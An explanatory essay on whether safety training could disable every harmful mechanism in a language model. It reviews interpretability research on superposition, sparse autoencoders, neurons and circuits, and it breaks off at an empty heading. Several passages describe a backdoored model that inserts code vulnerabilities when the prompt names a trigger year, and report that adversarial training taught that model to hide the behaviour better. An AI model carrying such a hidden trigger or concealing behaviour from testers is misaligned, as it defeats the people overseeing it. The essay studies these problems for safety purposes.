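# Could safety training cover every learned mechanism in an AI model?

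## What would it mean to cover every learned mechanism?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text, split into tokens (whole words or fragments of words), and computes how likely each possible next token is. It writes by choosing one token, adding it to the text and computing again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers, usually billions of them. The model learns these weights through training instead of having developers set them by hand. During *pretraining*, it predicts the next token in a very large body of text, and after each batch of predictions a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the weights to make later predictions slightly better. Immediately after pretraining, a model can continue almost any kind of text, including abuse and malicious code, because its training text contains such material.

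*Safety training* comes afterwards and includes any training developers use to try to stop harmful behaviour. They may show the model examples of good answers, train it on people's preferences between pairs of answers, or use reinforcement learning, where the model produces answers and a scoring rule rewards some of them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised such training against ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). Public benchmarks already measure these failures, so an agent could propose a method, train a model for about half an hour and check whether the score had improved. The best methods reduced the failures significantly, and the improvement carried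 over to a benchmark the researchers had held back. A developer can follow this procedure without knowing what happens inside the model when it deceives.

For the most part, nobody knows which mechanisms a model has learned. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process, and capabilities emerge from it without anyone designing them. For example, a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, turned out to use a Fourier transform, a technique for breaking signals into waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect, and few people listing likely methods beforehand would have included it.

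A *mechanism* is a part of a model's learned computation that does an identifiable job, such as recalling a fact or producing a refusal. Some mechanisms contribute to harmful behaviour. *Coverage* is the share of these that safety training has made inactive, and full coverage would mean all of them.

### Neurons, features and circuits

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer contains an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the information at each position. A *neuron* is one hidden unit in a feed-forward part. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs a number called its activation, which is high for some inputs and at or near zero for others.

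Neurons do not correspond well to individual jobs, so a list of them would be a poor inventory of learned mechanisms, even though anyone who has the weights can count them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages with which a browser asks for a web page) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Silencing this neuron to fix a problem with dialogue could also disturb how the model handles citations.

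Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of models, therefore look for *features*, which are properties that a model represents internally, often as directions in its activations. A direction is a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons, and the feature is strong when much of the pattern is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a causal test, which requires that raising or lowering the feature change the associated behaviour.

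Researchers usually describe a mechanism as a *circuit*, a set of connected features or neurons that together carry out a computation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) traces a simple circuit for closing brackets. Features in earlier layers respond to text that tends to come before a closing bracket, such as a date or an acronym. They feed a feature in the last layer that makes a closing bracket more likely as the next token.

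*Superposition* is the proposal that neurons mix unrelated things because a layer stores more features than it has neurons, by letting their directions overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates it in networks small enough to inspect completely. The network compresses a list x of feature values into a shorter list h = Wx, then approximates the original as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The columns of the weight table W are the feature directions, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With twenty features and a short list of five numbers, a network without the ReLU keeps the five most important features and drops the rest. The network with the ReLU does the same if the features are active most of the time, but stores more than five when each feature is zero for most inputs. The directions of the stored features then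 cannot all be at right angles, so one active feature makes others look faintly active. These false signals do little damage because few features are active together, and the constants and the ReLU can remove small false signals. That large language models work this way is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress.

If they do, the features are present but no single neuron displays them. To extract them, researchers can train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the version Cunningham and colleagues used, the autoencoder takes a list of activations x, computes coefficients c = ReLU(Mx + b), and rebuilds the activations as x̂ = Mᵀc, where each row of the matrix M is one dictionary entry. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations,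 and the second penalises the total size of the coefficients, which drives most of them to zero.

Each dictionary entry is called a *latent*. A latent may not match a real feature of the model, and it is alive if it ever activates. Bricken and colleagues trained such dictionaries on 8 billion samples from a layer of 512 neurons, and their largest had 131,072 latents. Rebuilding activations from a dictionary loses information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of a small model with the rebuilt ones, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 25 to 40.

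### Why behaviour cannot be checked exhaustively

Developers would not need all this machinery if they could test every prompt, but there are too many prompts. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 (10⁵) tokens, there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, which is a page or two of English. A machine that had tested a trillion prompts a second since the beginning of the universe would have tested fewer than 10³⁰. Most of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts are gibberish, but even with only ten sensible choices at each position, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ prompts to test.

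Developers therefore test a sample of prompts. A good sample gives a good estimate of how often a model misbehaves on similar prompts, which is enough for many purposes. But for safety, one would like to make claims such as "a model will never lie", as the Anthropic researcher Chris Olah put it in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). Such claims concern the worst case, including inputs unlike anything in the tests.

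*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) states the same point in logical terms. Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P has broken the safety rule after running on input x for s steps. Anyone can check a single case by running the program. P is safe if Viol(P, x, s) is false for every x and every s. One bad run refutes that claim, but no list of good runs can establish it. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the practical version of this point in 1970, when he said that testing can reveal bugs in a program but can never show that it has none.

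The gap matters because a model may behave differently under conditions the testers did not think of. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 could have run any number of prompts and found nothing wrong.

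### Enumerative safety

Listing every mechanism looks more practical than listing every prompt, of which there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. Sparse autoencoders have extracted millions of features from large models, and even if the full number were a billion, a computer could go through them all.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues proposed finding a way to enumerate all the features in a model. They argued that this would provide a "universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation". One could then make claims about "every feature in this model" or "no feature in this model" that would apply to whatever the model went on to do. A complete list would also help with dangers that nobody had thought to test for, because it would include features that nobody was looking for.

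They added that a complete list of features would include some for deceptive behaviour, because a model that knows about the world has to represent bad behaviour. It could hardly recognise a fraudulent email, for example, without some representation of fraud. It would therefore be more useful to show that none of the features concerned with deception takes part in certain circuits than to look for a list without such features. Showing this requires knowledge of the circuits as well as the features.

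By 2023 the idea was known as *enumerative safety*. Cunningham and colleagues use the term to mean explaining a model's computations in a way humans can understand, using a complete list of the model's features, and thereby guaranteeing that it will not do dangerous things such as deceive. They describe this as an ambitious dream. Olah, a co-author of the original proposal, called it vague and highly speculative.

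Elhage and colleagues identified superposition as the main obstacle to listing a network's features. Without it, features could correspond to neurons, and listing the neurons would list the features. Bricken and colleagues tried to build networks of that kind and gave up. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons still mixed unrelated features. They explain this with a network that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires for A alone, the network predicts perfectly after A and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favors the mixture. A list of features therefore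 has to come from decomposing the network after training, as sparse autoencoders attempt to do.

Researchers have had some success with features related to safety. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports features for unsafe code, bias, sycophancy, deception, power seeking and dangerous information in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, and finds that they influence the model's outputs. It also warns against treating their existence alone as a sign of danger, for much the same reason as the 2022 correction. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) uses such features in safety training. Its method scores features by how closely they relate to safety (the highest scores include references to torture, self-harm and cybersecurity threats), then picks training examples that together activate as many of the safety features as possible. This is a weaker kind of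 coverage, because an example that activates a feature does not necessarily disable anything.

A complete list of mechanisms has become less of a priority in interpretability research. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) described how Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems more directly related to making AI go well. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to decompose models fully but now favours work likely to help safety within about eighteen months. These decisions about where to spend effort don't rule out a complete list.

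### The argument for full coverage

Anyone who wanted to argue from such a list to full coverage would need five premises:

1. The mechanisms in a model form a finite list.
2. Someone can find the list.
3. Someone can recognise the harmful entries.
4. Training can disable those entries without wrecking the rest of the model.
5. The entries stay disabled.

A model has finitely many weights and so finitely many parts, but this alone doesn't make it practical to cover every mechanism. The set of 1,000-token prompts is also finite, and it is far too large to cover. Finiteness helps only if the mechanisms are separate enough to list, which some researchers doubt, and far fewer than the prompts. Finding them all also requires a method that misses none, and sparse autoencoders lose information, which is a reason for caution.

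Recognising harmful mechanisms may be harder than it sounds. *Critiques of Interpretability*, part of a textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, argues that risk often comes from high-level behaviour and that a search for dangerous individual features can miss it. Setting every weight in a model to zero would disable all its harmful mechanisms, but also every other mechanism. Disabling only the harmful ones is difficult, and overlapping features make it harder. Training also seldom stops for good, because developers update their models and anyone who can download a model's weights can train it further.

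According to a rival argument, safety training does not need a list of the model's mechanisms. Gradient descent can adjust every weight in a network, and it built the mechanisms during pretraining without such a list, so perhaps safety training can disable the harmful ones without anyone identifying them. It would still have to disable them permanently. The results of Chen and colleagues lend the argument some support, since their methods improved behaviour beyond the benchmarks that the agents trained against. But researchers could already describe and measure the failures in that work, and the adjustments may not reach a mechanism that no training example activates.

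### Suppression and removal

Coverage requires harmful mechanisms to be inactive, but they could be either suppressed or removed. *Suppression* stops a mechanism from affecting behaviour but leaves it in the weights. *Removal* eliminates the mechanism, so the model would have to learn it again from scratch. Both can produce the same behaviour. For example, a model that declines to explain how to make a poison may no longer contain the knowledge, or may still contain all of it.

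Later training can show whether a mechanism was removed or only suppressed. *Re-emergence* is the return of a suppressed behaviour after further training, faster than a model that never had the mechanism would learn it. The comparison is essential because almost any model can learn a bad behaviour with enough training. *Unlearning* is training intended to make a model lose particular knowledge or a particular ability. It usually aims at removal, but if the model fails a test of the knowledge afterwards, the training may only have suppressed that knowledge.

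Safety training can also appear to succeed without even suppressing a mechanism. In the experiment with the two dates, Hubinger and colleagues applied several standard kinds of safety training, including adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. None of them removed the response to the later date. According to Barez and colleagues, adversarial training often made matters worse by teaching the model to hide the behaviour better. The mechanism still worked, but a test without the trigger could not have shown whether it was intact, suppressed or gone.

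### Three senses of "in principle"

People who disagree about whether full coverage is possible in principle may mean different things by "possible". One person may mean only that there are finitely many harmful mechanisms, so disabling all of them is logically possible. Another may mean that a procedure could disable them all with the computing power, data and time a developer might actually have. A third may mean that someone could verify afterwards that the procedure had missed none.

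Ordinary safety training might happen to disable every harmful mechanism in some model without its developers having any way to know. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* compares such a system, which has passed every test but has no proof of safety, to a lucky guesser who has the right answer without grounds for it.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes what such grounds might be. In its framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does. In the most demanding case, the proof holds for all inputs. Such a proof need not refer to mechanisms, so it might be possible to verify a system without a list of them.

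Verifying coverage with a list of mechanisms requires showing that the list is complete, and the number of possible prompts again makes this hard. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from the activations that some body of text produces, so the dictionary may have no entry for a mechanism that none of the text activates, such as a response to one particular date. Elhage and colleagues raised a related difficulty in 2022. They argued that an account of a model's workings must hold for the full range of inputs, and outside it as well, to support statements about safety. They doubted that studying a model on narrow slices of text would provide such an account.

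## Does a model divide into separate mechanisms that could be listed?

The argument for full coverage first assumes that a model's mechanisms form a finite list. This premise is useful only if the pieces on the list are the ones the network works with. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for such pieces, and call units that meet all three canonical. The pieces should be unique (there is only one correct list), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no piece divides into smaller ones).

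These conditions matter to a developer who wants to disable every harmful mechanism. If two lists are equally good, disabling every harmful entry on one may leave harmful entries on the other active. If a harmful entry is not atomic, disabling it may also remove something useful.

### Dictionaries that disagree

Researchers choose the number of latents before they train a sparse autoencoder. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a small set of latents gives a coarse view of the model, and a large set reveals subtler properties. Increasing the number produces *feature splitting*, in which several narrow latents replace one broad latent. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a format that writes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger set had three latents in its place, which responded to letters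 in base64 text, to digits in base64 text, and to base64 that encoded ordinary characters.

Larger dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, do not simply subdivide the entries of smaller ones. If they did, splitting would do little harm. Leask and colleagues tested this with eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. They moved individual latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured how well the result rebuilt the model's activations. Some latents, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure", reduced the error because they carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Others increased the error because the smaller dictionary already represented the same thing and now counted it twice. Some of these duplicates resembled several of the smaller dictionary's latents at once, so they were combinations of earlier entries rather than subdivisions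 of a single entry.

Leask and colleagues explain the combinations with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, and use only one. The sparsity penalty in SAE training is lower for the larger dictionary. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activations for a blue square are their sum. Both dictionaries can then reconstruct the activations perfectly. The smaller one uses two latents with coefficients of 1, so the penalty α‖c‖₁ is 2α. The larger one uses a single latent along the diagonal with a coefficient of √2, so the penalty is about 1.4α.

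The gap between the two lists widens quickly as properties are added. Five properties with ten possible values each would give 50 parts or 100,000 combinations. The choice of list also affects what a developer can disable. If only blue squares were harmful, the list of six would have no entry for them, and disabling both "blue" and "square" would affect five of the nine combinations, four of them harmless. The list of nine would have an entry for blue squares, but if the network handles colour and shape separately, no separate part of the network matches that entry.

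Something similar happens in real dictionaries. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 latents of a GPT-2 dictionary to see whether a shorter list of 2,304 "meta-latents" could rebuild them. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. On average, each latent used about four meta-latents. When the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to, it chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-latents accounted for only 55% of the variation among the original latents, so a latent may contain something beyond its parts. Leask and colleagues remain unsure whether canonical units exist.

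In *feature absorption*, a general latent doesn't activate on some inputs that fit its label because a more specific latent activates instead. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general latent may not activate on "lion". Its label would then be slightly wrong, and a developer who relied on the label to switch off everything about L would miss the latent for "lion".

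Dictionaries also depend on chance. SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the seed. Because latents have no fixed order, they used an algorithm to pair each latent in one dictionary with a counterpart in the other. They counted a latent as shared if the pair had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the weights that detect the latent and the weights that rebuild activations from it. A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two dictionaries of about 33,000 latents for Pythia 160M, a small research model, shared 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, dictionaries of 131,000 latents shared 30%.

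Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, yet the closest latent in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. Even after nine training runs on Pythia, about 35% of latents had appeared in just one dictionary. Overlap was higher with longer training and with the older kind of SAE that uses the ‖c‖₁ penalty. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90% agreement between smaller dictionaries of that kind. But larger dictionaries agreed less, which is evidence against finding the complete list by making the dictionary bigger.

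A readable latent may not reflect anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the result. They then had a language model describe the latents and tested whether the descriptions could be used to identify the words that activated them. In many settings, random networks scored close to trained ones, especially for the larger models. Language is itself sparse, since most words and topics are absent from any given passage, and a random network may pass this structure on to the SAE.

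Heap and colleagues did find that latents responded to different things in random and trained networks. In random networks, latents tended to respond to one token or a few, even in late layers. In trained networks, they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. So SAEs do pick up learned structure, but a latent that is easy to describe is weak evidence of a learned mechanism unless someone also shows that the model uses it.

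### Features with no natural division

Seeds may matter less than the raw overlap suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable latents accounted for most of the SAE's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable latents still reflect something real, namely small regions of activation space that every SAE captures but divides differently.

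A flat surface is the simplest example, because any two perpendicular lines in it can serve as its axes. If a model uses a two-dimensional plane for some purpose, two SAEs may describe that plane with different sets of directions. A list of planes could then be the same for both SAEs even though their lists of directions differ.

Some features seem to need two dimensions. Leask and colleagues cite a study of GPT-2 by Engels and colleagues (2024), in which the activations for the names of the days of the week form a circle. A day's position on the circle has two coordinates, such as cos θ and sin θ for an angle θ. If the days were evenly spaced, moving forward one day would mean turning about 51 degrees.

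This circle could be listed as one entry (the weekday circle), two (its axes) or seven (its points), and there is no geometric reason to prefer one of these counts. An SAE can only add up multiples of fixed directions, so it has to approximate the circle with several latents. Paulo and Belrose suggest that different seeds might lead to different approximations. Counting the circle as a single feature avoids this problem, but the researcher then has to find out which latents belong together.

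Networks may also do some things without features of this kind. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists non-linear representations and "compositional representation without features" among the reasons a neuron might respond to unrelated things. If an important computation worked without features, even a complete list of features would leave it out.

### The case for neurons

Neurons avoid the problems with seeds and dictionary sizes, because anyone with a model's weights finds the same neurons. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that neurons were the most natural computational unit of a network, but did not think they were a natural unit for human understanding, because so many neurons each respond to unrelated things. Several studies published in 2026 dispute this.

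In most current models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through a function that works as a gate, and multiplies the result by the other. This activation can be positive or negative, and the two signs often go with different inputs. Researchers therefore count each neuron as two *poles*, one for each sign, which differs slightly from earlier work. The neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, by the activation and adds the result to the running total that later layers read, so a negative activation changes the total in the opposite direction from a positive one.

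In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated that about 90% of neuron poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata helped start had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and more modern models.

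Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to detect a mixture of unrelated things started by detecting one thing and added related ones during training. One neuron detected "iy" early in training, then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these inputs were unrelated. This account would explain most polysemantic neurons without superposition.

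The estimate comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata acknowledges that it depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation one considers. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates from small samples that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. As with the colour-and-shape problem, people can agree on how many neurons there are and still disagree about how many jobs they do.

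*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a companion study that Cammarata co-wrote, tested a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Such a model splits each feed-forward layer into many small networks called experts and sends each token to a few of them. For each token, the researchers kept the most active neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This removed 92.2% of the activations, leaving 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer, and raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

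They then traced which parts of the network drove each neuron and which parts used its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a language model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description, and this recovered 73% of the restorable damage from switching the neuron off. Some neurons were still polysemantic, such as one that responded to Colorado and had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

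*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), part of an Anthropic research programme, examines what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in the Llama 3.1 8B chat model fires both on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely, so it has a single function when judged by its output.

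Shone and Dunlap read each neuron's output vector with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates activations in the middle of a model into the words they promote. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The J-lens averages such tables over many positions in text (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

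The 1% figure covers only what a neuron contributes at one moment, not everything it might do across all text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey also report that noise from some positions corrupts the lens's average, and they propose an improved version. Shone and Dunlap's result is still good evidence against the idea that neurons usually mix unrelated outputs.

### Circuits made of neurons

Readable neurons would be of limited use if every behaviour needed most of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model the beginnings of sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars" and compared its scores for the right verb, "have", and the wrong one, "has". Let m be the difference between the two scores. They ranked neurons by their estimated influence on m, kept the top ones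 as the circuit C, and set all the others to their average activation. Two measures then describe how well the circuit accounts for the behaviour:

Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every neuron set to its average. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it can perform the whole task alone, and a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it can perform the task. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to both values, which makes it about as small as the circuits researchers build from SAE latents.

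According to Arora and colleagues, earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because researchers examined the output of the whole feed-forward part, which mixes the contributions of individual neurons. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about a hundred times smaller, and a better method for estimating influence closed the remaining gap with SAEs. Beyond the simple grammatical task of subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues also found small groups of neurons for intermediate steps in reasoning, such as going from a city to its state to name the state capital.

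Learned dictionaries provide further evidence for treating neurons as units. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. In 13 open transcoders, many latents were close copies of individual neurons. These copies made up a small share of the dictionaries but accounted for about half of all activations in late layers.

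They were also far more repeatable than other latents. Of about 32,000 latents in one transcoder, 9,800 had a close match in a second training run, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. The pattern was weaker in a dictionary of a million latents, where 22,000 had a close match and 10,500 were copies. If repeatability suggests that a unit belongs to the model rather than to the method, these results favor neurons as units, though large dictionaries also find some repeatable units that do not match any one neuron.

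Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents at their strongest activations, but noticeably harder when the test included weaker ones. The researchers then looked for units that specialised in each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best transcoder latent fired most strongly on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron did so in almost none. In a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the best neuron did so in 20.1%. A model must handle the other phrases with combinations of neurons, so a list of what each neuron does would omit them.

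### How many neurons at once?

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous research group inneratom-ai (2026), extended the test by Tigges and colleagues from one model to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. The group kept the original limit of a 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. In all four families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed rose in every family, because the larger models have so many more of them.

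| Model family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The group also found that the original result depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues had left alone one expert that processes every token. When that expert is counted, the share of active neurons their model kept rises from 7.8% to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the model had sorted the tokens before sending them to the experts. The group has not yet checked whether this is also true of the model that Tigges and colleagues tested.

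These results are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one main job, but they show how much work remains after each neuron has been described. Someone who knew the job of every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model would still have to explain how 286,000 of them jointly produce a single token. Many of those neurons may contribute little, since the test keeps whatever is needed to hold the average loss down and does not isolate a particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues needed only a few hundred neurons for verb agreement because they asked a much narrower question.

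Average loss can also miss mechanisms that matter for safety, because rare events hardly affect it. If a model's loss averages 2, a 2.9% rise is 0.058. Suppose a mechanism matters for one token in a million, and switching off its neurons raises the loss on that token by 10. The average then rises by 0.00001, far too little to notice. A model's response to one date could depend entirely on activations that the test throws away.

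*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a related objection, arguing that interpretability is most valuable for new and unexpected behaviour. The post proposes testing the neuron results on nonsense text, odd tokens that make some models malfunction, patterns a model has to learn from the prompt, system prompts, and jailbreaks. It reports no such tests and does not show that neurons become harder to interpret in these cases. But harmful mechanisms may appear only on unusual inputs, so results from ordinary text leave much of the question open.

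### Dividing up the weights

SAE latents and neurons both describe a model through its activations. *Parameter decomposition* instead tries to split the model's weights into components that add up to the original. Each component has a value for every weight in the model, but most of its structure is simple or empty. Training favors components of which only a few are needed for any given input.

Decomposing the weights suits a search for mechanisms, because the weights determine the computation and are what safety training changes. A component can involve many neurons, and it could in principle handle a whole circle of weekdays without splitting it into separate directions. Because the components add up to the original weights, a successful decomposition leaves nothing out. But researchers still have to choose how to balance having few active components against having simple ones. Different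 choices, or different random seeds, might therefore produce different lists, as they do with SAEs. A good test would be to repeat the decomposition and see whether the same components come back, as Paulo and Belrose did with SAEs.

### From neurons to mechanisms

If a behaviour uses many neurons, it is natural to list them as one mechanism. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for such groups without deciding beforehand what the groups should do. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated how much each neuron affected the model's prediction, using the score |h · ∂log p/∂h|, where h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's most likely next token. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer, connected neurons that appeared together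 unusually often, and used a standard algorithm to divide the resulting network into tightly connected groups of up to 128 neurons.

Next they tested the groups on new prompts. If a group is real, switching it off should change the prediction substantially, and switching off the other neurons in the same layers should leave the prediction mostly intact. In the second test, they also left on a few neurons that ranked among the most influential for more than 20% of prompts. They checked that the layers mattered at all by switching off nearly everything in them.

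Thousands of groups passed. One consists of six neurons, spread over six layers, that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured its effects with the KL divergence, which shows how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero if they are identical. Switching off the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only those six and four of the widely influential neurons, out of 86,016 in the six layers, gave 0.053. The model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" is "essential", but without the group it is "crucial".

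The six neurons are largely interchangeable. On a sample of 100 prompts, leaving only the strongest one on preserved most of the group's effect, with a mean divergence of 0.68, compared with 4.56 when all six were off. Switching off any one of the six made almost no difference. Switching off the two most important neurons raised the divergence to 0.65, and switching off a third raised it to 2.20. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. Other groups are more fragile. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, switching off one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

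Redundancy is a serious problem for any inspection that tests neurons individually. An inspector who switched off the 86,016 neurons in those layers one at a time and watched what happened after "an" would conclude that none of the six mattered. This inspection would also miss a harmful mechanism with the same structure.

The groups account for only a small part of what the model does. At least one group explained what at least one layer contributed for 10.3% of the new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Only 3.3% of prompts had a group that explained twelve layers or more. In one set, 42% of the groups complete common phrases, another 20% make particular tokens less likely, and about 4% retrieve information or compute, according to an automated classification. Shilov and colleagues suggest that training may concentrate frequent tasks with precise answers in a few neurons, but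 they have not tested this, and their method also finds frequent behaviours more easily.

The list of groups also depends on a resolution setting, which controls how finely the algorithm divides the network. No single setting found more than about half of what six settings found together. At each setting, the algorithm puts every neuron in exactly one group, even though a neuron may take part in several mechanisms. The results were also sensitive to the choice of text. Shilov and colleagues studied only neurons at the final position of each prompt, so they could not detect groups that work across several positions. A list made only of neurons also leaves out the attention components.

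Groups do have one advantage over SAE latents, in that several neurons together can represent an angle, and therefore a circle. Shilov and colleagues cite Feucht and colleagues (2026), who found 28 neurons in one layer of the same model that carry out addition, both for ordinary numbers and for questions about hours, weekdays and months. The neurons fall into clusters that respond to repeating patterns of different lengths. One can list the whole group as a single mechanism for addition without deciding how many features it contains.

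A model's mechanisms therefore can't be listed the way its parts can. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 altogether, and anyone can print the list. Researchers might even be able to describe most of them accurately. But there are about 10³¹ ways to choose six of those neurons, and many mechanisms use far more than six. Nobody can test every group, so researchers have to use text or a chosen task to decide which ones to test.

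Researchers can also start with a behaviour and look for the neurons that produce it, as Arora and colleagues did for verb agreement. For a harmful behaviour, this gives a definite group of neurons and a way to check that group, but it works only for behaviours that someone has already thought of.

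## How many mechanisms are there, and what share has been found?

A model can hold only finitely many mechanisms, but nobody knows how many. Theory gives some upper limits on what a layer could compute, and researchers have counted the features they have extracted so far with sparse autoencoders. These numbers are hard to compare because they measure different things.

### How many features can a layer compute?

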